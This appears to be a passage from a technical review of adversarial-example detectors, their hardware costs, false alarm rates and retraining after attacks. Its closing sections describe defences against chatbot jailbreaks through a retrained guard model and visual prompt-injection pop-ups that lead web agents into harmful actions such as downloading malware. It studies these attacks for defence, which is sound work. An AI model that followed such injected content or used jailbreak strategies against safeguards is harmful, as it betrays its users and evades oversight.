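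The design combines RISC-V, an open standard for processors, with NVDLA, an open accelerator design. Across six classifiers and three detection networks, it was on average 1.42 times as fast as existing accelerators. Running a detector can still add time. Suppose the detector needs as much computation as the classifier, as in the naive design that Chen and Ray describe in *GERALT*, and an existing accelerator takes twice as long to run both as to run the classifier alone. A speed-up of 1.42 would reduce the time for both to 1.41 times what the existing accelerator takes for the classifier alone. The false alarm rate depends on which detector the operator installs.

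### The path through the network

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, avoided running another neural network. Their detector works out which neurons led the classifier to its answer and compares them with the neurons that usually lead to that answer. The most accurate version works as follows:

1. Start from the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. In the layer before it, find the smallest group of neurons that together contribute at least half of its value. If the value is 10 and the contributions are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the group consists of the first two neurons.
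3. Do the same for each neuron in the group, and continue back to the first layer. The selected neurons are the input's activation path.
4. Measure how much this path overlaps with the class path, which combines the paths of training images that the classifier correctly put in the same class.
5. Let a set of small decision trees decide from the overlap whether to raise an alarm.

A classifier that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign should reach that answer by an unusual path. Detection works best when the classes have distinct paths. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the paths of ten ImageNet classes overlapped by 36% on average. In ResNet18, a deeper classifier, the paths of the ten CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 61%.

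Finding the paths in software took 15 times as long as classification on AlexNet and 51 times as long on ResNet50, because the program must store and sort a huge number of contributions. Gan and colleagues therefore designed extra circuits for an accelerator and tried simpler ways to select neurons. One compares each contribution with a fixed threshold and stores a single bit. Another works forwards, so the extra circuits select neurons in one layer while the accelerator computes the next. The table shows the simulated run time as a multiple of the time for the classifier alone.

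| Version | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, with sorting | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backwards, sorting in half of the layers | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backwards, with fixed thresholds | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forwards, with fixed thresholds | 1.02 | 2.1 |

Ptolemy's well-known overhead of 2% applies to only one version running on AlexNet, a rather small network. On ResNet18, the same version doubles the run time. Working forwards also hides the time taken by the extra computation without removing the computation itself, so this version still uses 16% more energy on AlexNet. A better compromise on AlexNet may be to sort but examine only the last three layers, which takes 1.1 times as long as the classifier alone and is almost as accurate as examining all eight.

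Gan and colleagues mostly report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked input gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The slowest version reached 0.94 on AlexNet. If the scores of ordinary and attacked inputs follow two normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.94 means that the detector catches 71% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 19% at 0.1%.

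Gan and colleagues report only one false alarm rate, 0% on a classifier called DenseNet, with every attack detected. They do not say how many ordinary images they tested. They also tested adaptive attackers who imitated the activations of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's AUC fell as the attackers imitated more layers. These attackers matched activations because the path itself is hard to optimise. Gan and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer search for matching paths would succeed.

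### Randomly thinned versions of the classifier

Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, compare the classifier with thinned versions of itself that leave out some of the weights. As in feature squeezing, the score is the total change in the class probabilities, but the detector disturbs the model and leaves the image as it is:

1. Run the full classifier and note how confident it is.
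2. Choose how much to thin the network. The more confident the answer, the heavier the thinning.
3. In each filter (a small group of weights), leave out a random number of weights, starting with the smallest.
4. Run the thinned network and calculate the score.
5. If the score is very small, accept the input. If it is very large, raise an alarm. Otherwise thin the network again at random and use the average, up to a maximum of four or eight runs. If the result is still unclear, accept the input.

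Step 2 ties the disturbance to confidence to limit false alarms. Slight disturbances miss high-confidence attacks, as in feature squeezing, while strong ones also change the answer on many ordinary images. When Samavatian and colleagues injected the same large errors for every input, the false alarm rate was 80%. Leaving out weights regardless of their size gave a rate above 90%.

The researchers added the design to an existing FPGA accelerator and compared it with the same accelerator without a detector. The protected classifier took 1.53 times as long on ResNet50 and twice as long on VGG16, another image classifier. The slowdown is limited because the accelerator skips the missing weights and more than 80% of inputs need only one thinned run. In software, the same method took 15 to 25 times as long as the unprotected classifier on a graphics processor and 2.4 to 4.5 times as long on an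 ordinary processor. The graphics processor spent most of its time on a slow routine for generating random numbers, so better software might close much of the gap.

The extra circuits raise power consumption by only about 4%, but the chip also runs for longer. As a result, the energy used per image, which determines how long a battery lasts, rises by roughly 60% to 110%.

On ImageNet photographs, the detector caught 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, with a false alarm rate of 6% on both. Samavatian and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, which caught 55% of attacks on VGG16 at the same false alarm rate. On ResNet50 it caught 79% with 3% false alarms, so the detector's advantage there is less clear. On a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a 6% rate would mean about 6,500 false alarms an hour.

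The detector caught 84% to 100% of the examples made by adaptive attackers who tried to imitate the class probabilities of an ordinary image. When the attackers put more weight on the imitation, detection fell to 81% on VGG16 and 39% on ResNet50. These attacks needed alterations four to five times as large, which were clearly visible, and most attempts on ResNet50 failed to fool even the unprotected classifier.

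### A small detector on the device

Many devices only take pictures and leave classification to a cloud server. Moitra and colleagues designed *RobustEdge* for this arrangement. A detector on the device checks each image and sends it to the server only if it looks natural. The detector is a separate three-layer network of about 12 kilobytes, small enough to stay in the chip's cache.

Moitra and colleagues train each layer to give small outputs for ordinary images and large ones for attacked images. After the first layer, the detector compares the average output with two limits. Images with an average below the lower limit go to the cloud, and those with an average above the upper limit stay on the device. Only images between the limits go on to the next layer, and the last layer has a single limit. Stopping early cut the energy used for detection by 66%.

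In a simulation of a custom accelerator, RobustEdge used 25 and 64 times less energy than two earlier designs, including the detector network by Metzen and colleagues. Those designs have to run a large part of the classifier before they can detect an attack. RobustEdge had an AUC above 0.95 for most gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, but only 0.8 and 0.7 for Carlini-Wagner examples. None of the attacks was designed to fool the detector itself.

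Moitra and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, but their other results allow an estimate. With the detector in place, the share of ordinary images that reached the classifier and were classified correctly fell from 62% to 59% on CIFAR-100 and from 53% to 50% on TinyImageNet. The detector must therefore have held back about 5% of the ordinary images that the classifier would have classified correctly on CIFAR-100, and about 6% on TinyImageNet. These false alarms are hard to correct because the image never leaves the device, so nobody elsewhere can review it.

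The energy savings also depend on how common attacks are. In the tests, half of all images were attacks, so a good detector halved the number of transmissions. Moitra and colleagues also ran the detector on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, and measured the current. Checking an image took between 6% and 28% as much energy as sending it over Wi-Fi, depending on how many layers the detector needed. The device would therefore have to hold back at least 6% of its images to save any energy. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the detector uses more energy than it saves, unless it also holds back enough ordinary images.

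### Power, radio emissions and performance counters

Some detectors measure physical signals from the chip while the classifier runs, rather than examining the input or the values the network computes. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so unusual activations can show up in power measurements. Someone who licenses a classifier and can't inspect its internals can still measure the power the chip draws.

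Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, tried this on two commercial microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in household devices. They put a resistor in the power supply line and recorded the voltage across it while the classifier computed its last layer. Before deployment, they recorded about 100 ordinary inputs of each class, chose one recording per class as the template and calculated how strongly the others correlated with it. In use, the detector correlates each new recording with the template of the predicted class. It raises an alarm if a statistical test gives a probability below one in 100,000 that an ordinary input would produce a correlation this unusual.

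Classification alone took 0.96 milliseconds, and classification with detection took 2.62 milliseconds, or 2.7 times as long. The device can also release its answer immediately and leave the analysis to another microcontroller. The alarm then arrives between 13 milliseconds and 0.9 seconds later, depending on the connection, and by then the device may have acted on the wrong answer.

In 318,400 tests with images and spoken words, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The published detection rate of 99.984% implies that the tests included about 250,000 attacks and 70,000 ordinary inputs. If so, the true false alarm rate under these conditions is probably below 0.005%, far lower than for any other prototype here.

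It is reasonable to wait for a replication of Paul and Zuzak's results. Their printed formula is meant for the average of a sample, not for a single recording. With 100 reference recordings, it would flag nearly two thirds of ordinary inputs, so their software presumably calculates something else. Power consumption also changes with temperature and as the chip ages. Paul and Zuzak expect this to cause false alarms and recommend recording new reference data from time to time. An operator would also have to do this after every classifier update. Their adaptive attacker only weakened standard attacks until the alarm stopped, and by then the classifier classified the inputs correctly again. An attacker who searched for inputs with a normal power signature would be a harder test.

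EMShepherd, an earlier detector, records the electromagnetic emissions of accelerators on FPGAs and trains a second classifier to recognise suspicious recordings. Paul and Zuzak list its delay as 169 milliseconds and its accuracy as over 90%, but that accuracy figure does not give the false alarm rate. UniGuard, like AdvScan, uses power consumption.

SAMURAI (2025) reads performance counters, circuits that count events inside the chip as it works. *BARE-AI* (2026) gives an idea of the overhead of such monitoring, although it targets bit-flip attacks, which change the stored model, not the input. Built-in monitors were estimated to make four image classifiers about 10% slower on average and raise energy use by about 2.5%. The estimates were scaled from an existing accelerator called Eyeriss, with no measurements on a new chip.

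### Comparing the prototypes

DNNShield's 1.53 is a slowdown relative to having no detector, while DNNGuard's 1.42 is a speed-up relative to running a detector on other hardware, so the two figures don't show which design is faster. For example, suppose a classifier takes 10 milliseconds on an accelerator without a detector. With a detector, it takes 15 milliseconds on a new accelerator, 21 on an existing one and 200 on an ordinary processor. The new accelerator's designers could report an overhead of 50%, a speed-up of 1.4 or a speed-up of 13.

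The classifier also matters, as the two columns for Ptolemy show. So does the threshold, because a detector allowed more false alarms can often decide with less computation. A fair ranking would therefore compare detectors with the same classifier, type of hardware and false alarm rate.

Gan and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they rebuilt DeepFense on the simulated accelerator they used for their own detector, Ptolemy. The fastest version of Ptolemy had 89% less time overhead than DeepFense with one defender, and its AUC was 0.11 higher than DeepFense's with 16 defenders. But they built the DeepFense version themselves, and they compared AUC rather than detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

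| Prototype | How the designers tested it | Baseline | Result against the baseline | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFense | Two FPGAs, with estimated power | Same detector on Jetson boards | 2.7 to 193 times as many images per joule | 2.9% to 27.6% on MNIST |
| DNNGuard | Design based on RISC-V and NVDLA | Other accelerators | 1.42 times as fast | Depends on the installed detector |
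| Ptolemy | Simulation | Same accelerator, no detector | 1.02 to 195 times the run time | 0% in one test, otherwise only AUC |
| DNNShield | FPGA | Same accelerator, no detector | 1.53 to 2 times the run time | 6% on ImageNet |
| RobustEdge | Simulation, and a Raspberry Pi | Earlier detectors | 25 to 64 times less energy for detection | Not reported, about 5% to 6% by estimate |
| AdvScan | Two commercial microcontrollers | Same microcontroller, no detector | 2.7 times the run time | No false alarms observed |

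## GERALT, a prototype for detection and model update on edge devices

In GERALT, a small detection network processes the image first, and the classifier continues from that network's intermediate results, which saves the classifier most of its own computation. Other detectors that look inside a classifier usually read its intermediate results after it has computed them.

Chen and Ray presented the design at a circuits conference in 2023. *Guarding Deep Learning Systems with Boosted Evasion Attack Detection and Model Update*, a journal paper, followed in 2024. "Boosted" here means accelerated. According to RISING Lab's *Publications* (2023), a list kept by Ray's research group, Dipal Halder and Kazi Mejbaul Islam joined them as authors of the journal paper. According to the University of Florida (2023), the paper presents a hardware and software infrastructure for protecting against evasion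 attacks. It also covers updating the models when a new attack appears.

### One image through the system

GERALT speeds up feature squeezing, a detector that compares a classifier's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it. With two kinds of simplification, feature squeezing runs the classifier three times per image. Chen and Ray instead run a smaller network three times and only part of the classifier. Their main example uses AlexNet as the classifier and SqueezeNet, which is about 50 times smaller, as the detection network.

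The three detection networks share one set of weights, so they are copies of the same network. Three copies would give three identical answers on the same input, so presumably one copy receives the original image and the other two receive squeezed versions. A photograph of a stop sign then goes through the system as follows:

1. The chip loads the image from main memory into the buffers of the three detection networks.
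2. Each detection network runs its first few layers.
3. At a chosen layer, the connection point, the chip also writes the intermediate result to a separate memory, the reuse buffer.
4. The detection networks run their remaining layers and produce their answers. If the answers differ too much, the detector raises an alarm.
5. Meanwhile, the classifier reads the reuse buffer, starts at one of its late layers and works out the class, "stop sign".
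6. The detection networks start on the next image while the classifier is still finishing this one.

In the version Chen and Ray chose, the data leave SqueezeNet after a block of layers called fire5 and enter AlexNet at its fifth convolution layer, conv5. AlexNet's first four convolution layers therefore never run. The table shows how much work this saves, calculated for a common version of AlexNet with 43 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels.

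| Part of AlexNet | Runs in GERALT? | Share of multiplications | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four convolution layers | No | 78% | 3% |
| Fifth convolution layer | Yes | 14% | 1% |
| Three fully connected layers | Yes | 8% | 96% |

The shares differ so much because a convolution layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once. GERALT skips most of AlexNet's arithmetic but still needs nearly all of its weights. Chen and Ray write that the design avoids storing most of the classifier's kernel weights. This is true of the convolution layers, but the standard fully connected layers would still take up a lot of memory.

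### Choosing the connection point

Separately trained networks represent images differently. A layer outputs a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, and the receiving layer takes a fixed number of channels of a fixed size. Chen and Ray considered only pairs of layers with the same number of channels. To match the sizes, they either resized the grids before passing them on or changed the detection network's structure to produce the right size.

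They trained the networks on 51,839 traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. AlexNet alone classified 93.63% of images correctly. The table shows the accuracy for the five pairs of layers they tested both ways.

| Output of SqueezeNet layer | Input to AlexNet layer | Accuracy with resizing | Accuracy with changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire4 | relu5 | 76.57% | 87.43% |
| fire5 | relu5 | 68.57% | 89.14% |
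| fire4 | conv5 | 60.00% | 91.20% |
| pool2 | conv5 | 32.57% | 94.23% |
| fire5 | conv5 | 56.57% | 94.70% |

The best accuracy with resizing was 76.57%. Chen and Ray call this a drop of 13%, but in their table it is 17 percentage points below AlexNet alone. They attribute the poor results to information lost in resizing and to a mismatch between the two layers. The pool2 results suggest that the mismatch matters more, since pool2 gave the worst accuracy with resizing and nearly the best with a changed structure.

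Chen and Ray also conclude from the resizing tests that the choice of SqueezeNet layer matters more than the choice of AlexNet layer, because moving the entry point often left the accuracy unchanged. But several of these cases compared entry at relu4 with entry at conv5, the next layer. These two settings perform the same calculation, because a relu layer only replaces negative numbers with zero and the output of a standard SqueezeNet block contains no negative numbers. Their accuracies were identical for every SqueezeNet layer tested. With a changed structure, the entry point clearly did matter, and conv5 beat relu5 by about four to six points.

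The rise from 93.63% to 94.70% is weak evidence that the connection improves the classifier. Chen and Ray picked the best of 18 settings, which favours settings that scored well by chance. The test set may also have been small. The accuracies of the first 15 settings all match a whole number of correct images out of 175 (76.57%, for example, is 134 out of 175), which would be unlikely if they had tested thousands. With 175 images, a gain of one percentage point would be about two images. The last three settings, including the best, don't fit this pattern, so Chen and Ray may have tested them on different images.

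A second pair of networks gave similar results. ResNet-50 alone had an accuracy of 96.05%. When it took over from ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, the accuracy was 95.92%, 96.29% or 96.37%, depending on where the data entered ResNet-50. The best setting skipped the first three stages of ResNet-50, which do about 44% of the multiplications in the standard version. If the layers are named in the usual way, the data in this setting came from the first layer of ResNet-18, so very little processing replaced those three stages. Chen and Ray take the results as a sign that connection points work for other networks too. The results could also mean that reading traffic signs is too easy to need all 50 layers.

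GERALT replaces the classifier's first layers, whereas a detector that runs beside a classifier leaves it unchanged. The combined network can therefore misclassify an ordinary sign that the old classifier got right, even if overall accuracy stays the same. An operator would have to test the combined network as a new classifier before deploying it in a car.

### The hardware

Chen and Ray built the accelerator on a Xilinx VCU118, an FPGA development board. The accelerator has 64 processing channels, each a three-by-three group of arithmetic units. The detection networks use 63 of the channels, presumably 21 each, and the classifier uses one.

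Chen and Ray chose this ratio so that both parts would take about the same time. The split is uneven because the detection networks run in full, three at a time, while the classifier has only its last layers left to run. For example, each part might take 10 milliseconds, with the detection networks reaching the connection point after 4 milliseconds.

| Time | Detection networks | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
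| 0 ms | Start image 1 | Idle |
| 4 ms | Pass on the intermediate result | Starts image 1 |
| 10 ms | Finish image 1, start image 2 | Still on image 1 |
| 14 ms | Pass on the intermediate result | Finishes image 1, starts image 2 |

The system then processes one image every 10 milliseconds, although each image takes 14 milliseconds from start to finish. The detector's results for image 1 are ready before the classification, so a device could withhold a suspicious classification. This is not possible when a slower detector raises its alarm after the device has acted.

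Running the networks this way needs extra memory for intermediate results. Each group of channels has a pair of "ping-pong" buffers. A layer reads from one buffer and writes to the other, and the two swap roles for the next layer. The chip fills the reuse buffer at the same speed, so no arithmetic unit has to wait for it.

The small detection network makes up for some of this memory. The FPGA has 76 megabits (9.5 megabytes) of on-chip memory, so it could hold a 4.8-megabyte network but would have to fetch the weights of a 240-megabyte one repeatedly from main memory. Chen and Ray attribute GERALT's energy efficiency partly to fewer reads from main memory and partly to its smaller on-chip memory. They also compared GERALT with a graphics processor, but only on energy, because the processor's computation is hard to scale down to an edge device.

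### Three times as fast as what?

Chen and Ray used two baselines. One was Eyeriss, a well-known accelerator described in 2017. The other was the architecture of Dandelion, an earlier design from their own group, with the same amount of processing hardware as GERALT. On each baseline, they ran three full classifiers one after another and, separately, the optimised feature squeezing without reusing intermediate results.

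The abstract claims a speed-up of more than three times over "standard accelerators like Eyeriss". The results section attributes a threefold speed-up to reusing intermediate results, which suggests that the baseline is the optimised detector rather than three full classifiers. The baseline determines how long an operator would wait for a result. If AlexNet takes 10 milliseconds, running it three times takes 30, and a threefold speed-up over that would allow both detection and classification in 10, the same time as one unprotected classification. A threefold speed-up over the optimised detector would bring the total below 10 milliseconds, because that detector is already faster than three runs of AlexNet.

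Skipping layers probably can't explain a threefold gain by itself. Suppose that running time is proportional to the number of multiplications and that everything runs in sequence. Let $A$ be the time for AlexNet and $S$ the time for all three detection networks. The speed-up from skipping 78% of AlexNet is

$$\frac{S + A}{S + 0.22A}$$

This reaches 3 only if $S$ is at most about a sixth of $A$. SqueezeNet has far fewer weights than AlexNet, but as a convolutional network it uses each weight many times, so three copies are unlikely to be that fast. Some of the speed-up probably comes from running the networks in parallel.

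Neither comparison shows the overhead of adding GERALT to a device that has no detector. To measure that, Chen and Ray would have had to run AlexNet alone on the same hardware, as the DNNShield paper did with its classifiers.

### Detection without a false alarm rate

Chen and Ray report a detection rate of 94.8% and a detection accuracy 0.5% higher than ordinary feature squeezing achieves. They give no false alarm rate, and the detection rate means little without one.

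The original feature squeezing had false alarm rates of 4.0% to 8.3%, which give a rough idea of what to expect from GERALT. At a rate of 5%, with one decision per sign, GERALT would raise about ten false alarms an hour in a car that passed 200 signs an hour. That would be far too many if the car slowed down or stopped at each one. It might be acceptable if the car only saved flagged images for engineers to look at later, although they would have to sort through a lot of ordinary signs.

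GERALT may also raise false alarms on different images than ordinary feature squeezing does. It compares SqueezeNet's outputs instead of the protected classifier's, at least if the score uses only the detection networks. A small, distant sign could then cause an alarm because squeezing changes SqueezeNet's output, even though AlexNet's last layers would have classified the sign correctly. The detector could also miss an alteration that fools AlexNet's last layers but leaves SqueezeNet's outputs unchanged. The shared first layers should make such disagreements between the networks rarer, but Chen and Ray did not measure them.

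The evaluation also covered only one attack, DeepFool, which makes the kind of small change that squeezing removes well. Stickers on a stop sign are a much larger change, so the 94.8% can't be used to predict how often GERALT would detect them.

Chen and Ray did not test an adaptive attacker, who would search for a change that gives the wrong class in AlexNet's last layers and the same answer in all three copies of SqueezeNet. To follow gradients, the attacker would need the weights of both networks or good imitations of them. Keeping the design secret gives limited protection. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares three authors with the journal paper, states that attacks on AI accelerators can expose sensitive information such as the model's architecture.

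For now, GERALT is best seen as a faster way to run a known detector. Before using it to trigger any action, an operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on a long series of ordinary images from the device's camera, then choose a threshold and measure the detection rate again at that threshold.

### Updating the models

According to the abstract of the journal paper, its scheme saves 14 hours per update for a new attack. This saving could come from several steps of the update cycle. Generating examples of the attack can take hours. At half a second per image, altering each of the 51,839 traffic-sign photographs once would take about seven hours. Training can also take hours, and a smaller network usually trains faster.

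Sending a smaller network saves time too, and this part is easy to estimate. Transfer time is size divided by bandwidth, with the size in bits:

$$t = \frac{8 \times \text{size in megabytes}}{\text{bandwidth in megabits per second}}$$

The next table compares a 240 MB model with a 4.8 MB one, a ratio of 50 to 1, like that between AlexNet and SqueezeNet. The figures are illustrative and do not come from GERALT.

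| Bandwidth | 240 MB | 4.8 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 5 hours 20 minutes | 6 minutes 24 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 32 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3 minutes 12 seconds | 4 seconds |

At 1 Mbit/s, the smaller model saves about 31 minutes of transfer time per device. This saving would reach 14 hours only on a link of about 0.04 Mbit/s, or if about 27 devices took turns on one 1 Mbit/s link. For these models on an ordinary connection, most of a 14-hour saving would have to come from other steps, such as training.

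The size of an update also depends on which part of GERALT changes. The three detection networks share their weights, so an operator only has to send one copy. Engineers can retrain the layers after the connection point without affecting the classifier. But if they retrain the layers before it, the classifier receives different intermediate results, so they have to test it again and perhaps retrain it too. The classifier's remaining layers hold about 97% of the weights in the standard AlexNet, so an update that includes them would take about 31 of the original 32 minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s.

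Lowering the detector's threshold requires almost no data. It may be enough if the new attack's scores fall just below the old threshold, but it can't fix a detector that gives the attack the same scores as ordinary images. It also causes more false alarms on every device that receives the change.

The importance of saving 14 hours depends on how long the rest of the update takes. If an attack is spreading and engineers already have labelled examples, updating a device 14 hours earlier means its camera takes 1.5 million fewer frames with the vulnerable version, at 30 frames a second. If staff first need a week to notice the attack and sort real examples from false alarms, the same saving shortens the whole process by about 8%. A lower false alarm rate could then save more time than faster training, because staff would have fewer ordinary images to discard.

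## Experiments on retraining after an attack is detected

Retraining on examples of an attack usually makes a model much better at recognising those examples. In several of the experiments below, the updated model caught all or nearly all of them. But retraining often increased false alarms, and attackers who could study the new version sometimes found it as easy to evade as the old one.

### How false alarms get into the training data

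The flagged inputs that an operator collects for an update include false alarms, which checking the labels is supposed to remove. In the earlier example of a service with one million inputs a day, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% flagged 95 attacks and about 1,000 ordinary inputs. If the operator labelled all of these inputs as attacks, 91% of the labels would be wrong.

The damage from false alarms depends on which model the operator retrains. A detector trained on ordinary inputs labelled "attack" will flag more inputs like them, and the new false alarms then enter the next round of training. A classifier's training labels record the class of each input, not whether someone tampered with it, so an ordinary stop sign that caused a false alarm is harmless in the classifier's training data as long as its label is still "stop sign". It does harm if an automatic rule treats every flagged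 input as misclassified and changes its label.

Human review removes most of the errors. Suppose a reviewer judges 95% of attacks and 95% of ordinary inputs correctly. The reviewer labels 90 attacks and 50 ordinary inputs as attacks, so 36% of the examples labeled as attacks are still mislabeled. If a second reviewer checks independently and the operator keeps only the examples both label as attacks, about 86 attacks and two or three ordinary inputs remain. Real reviewers would do somewhat worse, because the same inputs tend to confuse both.

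An attacker can exploit retraining by deliberately setting off alarms with harmless inputs. If the operator trains on them as attacks, the updated detector will flag honest users who send similar inputs, and the operator may switch it off. Operators can limit how many training examples come from any one account, although this helps little against an attacker with many accounts. They can also keep a trusted set of ordinary inputs from before the attack and reject any update that raises many more alarms on that set.

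Mixing the flagged inputs with ordinary data keeps the model from learning that everything is an attack. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two average errors,

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the attack examples. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a retrained detector behaves as if half of all inputs were attacks, so the operator has to reset the threshold afterwards. The ordinary examples also have to resemble the attacks. If every attack example contains a pop-up window and no ordinary example does, the model can separate the two groups perfectly by looking for pop-ups.

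### Labels from a second model

*ARIoTEDef* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) automates the labelling for networks of internet-connected devices. An attacker typically scans such a network, infects a device and then uses it, for example to flood a target with traffic. The infection is hard to recognise when it happens, but the flood is conspicuous. When the system detects a flood, a second model goes back through the log and predicts which earlier traffic was the infection. The system then retrains its "infection detector", the classifier under attack here, on the newly labelled traffic and the original training data. The method relies on attacks having visible consequences, and a misclassified photograph often has none.

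Huang and colleagues measured the result with the F1 score, calculated from precision $P$ and detection rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

After one round of retraining, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.87 on traffic not used for the update. Precision was 0.82, which implies a detection rate of about 93%. However, nobody had altered this traffic to evade the model, so the experiment shows that the system can learn a new pattern of infection, but not that it can resist an attacker who responds to the update.

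That result came from adding only confirmed infections to the training data. When Huang and colleagues also added false alarms that the second model had corrected to "ordinary", the F1 score was 0.82 and precision fell to 0.77. With the corrected false alarms alone, F1 was 0.72 and precision was 0.64. The lower precision is surprising, since corrected false alarms should teach a model to raise fewer of them. Huang and colleagues do not explain it.

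In the tests with adversarial examples, the second model also relabeled traffic that the infection detector had classified as ordinary, so its threshold determined how many errors entered the training data. The table shows average results on unaltered traffic.

| Threshold of the second model | Infections labelled correctly | Ordinary samples labelled "infection" | Share of infections found |
|---|---|---|---|
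| 0.5 | 73 | 2 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 14 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 153 | 100 | 44% |

Huang and colleagues chose 0.01 because it gave the highest F1 score. At that setting, about 40% of the samples labelled "infection" were ordinary traffic. The F1 score does not measure how those labels affect another model trained on them.

### Repeated rounds of attack and update

The aim of continual adversarial defence is to learn from attacks as they arrive. Huang and colleagues simulated this with an attacker who had full knowledge of the infection detector and altered 318 infection samples to evade it. The system labelled the altered samples and retrained, and the attacker then altered the same 318 again to evade the new version. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

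| Rounds | Altered infections caught | Unaltered infections caught | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 39.6% | 0.72% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 64.9% | 75.6% | 3.98% | 60.9% |
| 40 | 71.0% | 71.9% | 5.24% | 53.6% |
| 80 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 4.92% | 57.7% |

The detector got much better at catching infections, but its false alarm rate rose almost sevenfold. Huang and colleagues call the loss of precision almost negligible compared with the gain in detection. That judgment is defensible on their test set, where one sample in 13 was an infection and the final version caught 135 more infections and raised 165 more false alarms. If one sample in 10,000 were an infection, precision would fall from 0.55% to 0.17%, and staff would check about 600 alarms, instead of 180, to find each infection.

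Huang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to training on the altered samples, which narrows what the detector classifies as ordinary. The second model's labelling errors are another likely cause, but the experiment did not separate the two. Standard adversarial training had a false alarm rate nearly 12 percentage points higher than the 80-round version.

The gains were much smaller when the attacker started from new infections in every round. The detector then caught 14.5% of altered infections after five rounds, 14.3% after ten and 6.7% after 20. Some of the difference may be due to small samples, because dividing the test data left only 53, 28 and 15 infections per round, so the 6.7% is one infection out of 15. Still, the 82% from the first experiment is not a reliable estimate for an operator whose attackers keep using new infections.

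Malware classifiers can lose the benefit of an update even faster. In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) trained a neural network to generate altered malware samples, using program feature lists from 20,000 files. They then retrained five classifiers on the altered samples, and all five caught 100% of them. Next they retrained the generator against the updated classifiers. They repeated the test with two older generators, Mal-LSGAN and MalGAN. The table shows how many of the newly generated samples each classifier caught.

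| Classifier | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29% | 100% | 16.96% |
| Decision tree | 0.88% | 20.07% | 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 0% | 14.37% | 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 100% | 43.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.66% | 11.14% | 87.29% |

The 100% result on collected samples therefore did not show how long the update would last. Against the random forest and gradient boosting, Mal-LSGAN never recovered, while Mal-D2GAN recovered almost completely. Hoang and colleagues report no false alarm rates, so it is unclear how many harmless programs the retrained classifiers would have blocked.

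The attacker in this experiment needs access to the updated classifier's outputs. Antivirus companies can hardly prevent this, because anyone can install their product. An online service can gain time by limiting queries or monitoring its query log.

The value of an update depends on how fast the attacker and the operator work. If the attacker needs $a$ days to evade a new version and the operator then needs $u$ days to release the next one, the classifier withstands the attack for $a/(a+u)$ of the time. If the attacker needs one day and the operator seven, the classifier withstands the attack one day in eight. If the operator also needs only one day, this rises to half the time. Retraining may not be the slow part, since each round in *ARIoTEDef* took about 55 seconds.

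### Updating from a single example

Much of the operator's delay comes from waiting for enough examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one example per attack is enough. They protected three chatbots of that time, including GPT-4o, with a guard, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks suspected jailbreaks. The update worked as follows:

1. Take one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies.
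2. Have a language model write 1,000 similar attempts for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the guard on these attempts, mixed with ordinary prompts.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses the same share of ordinary prompts as before.

The success rate of new attempts with the same strategies fell by an average of 99.6%, and that of variants the guard had not seen in training fell by 93.6%. The variants are the more realistic test, since attackers modify a method once it stops working. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated guard.

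They also tested quicker updates. A list of text patterns written by a language model reduced the success of known strategies more than 15-fold after one example, but was much less effective against the variants. An operator could still use such a list as a stopgap, because it is easy to remove if it blocks honest users.

Every method raised the refusal rate on ordinary prompts somewhat, and the retrained guard raised it least. This result may be too favourable, because the ordinary prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues note that the guard had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so part of the improvement may come from training on this particular kind of prompt. A service whose users write differently could get more false alarms. Most WildChat prompts presumably look nothing like a jailbreak,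 so the test barely measures how often the guard refuses harmless prompts that do.

The experiment also left out the labelling step. Peng and colleagues assumed that an operator can recognise successful jailbreaks after the fact, and they treated another model's labels as correct. If a harmless prompt were mistaken for an attack at this step, the language model would generate 1,000 variations of it, all labelled as attacks. But an operator who starts from six examples can have several people check each one.

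### Harmless pop-ups after an update

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how retraining can increase false alarms. A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for its user, for example to find the cheapest hotel in New York. An attacker who controls part of a page can display a pop-up that leads the agent into a harmful action, such as downloading malware. The detector WARD checks the page for such attacks and stops the agent if it finds one.

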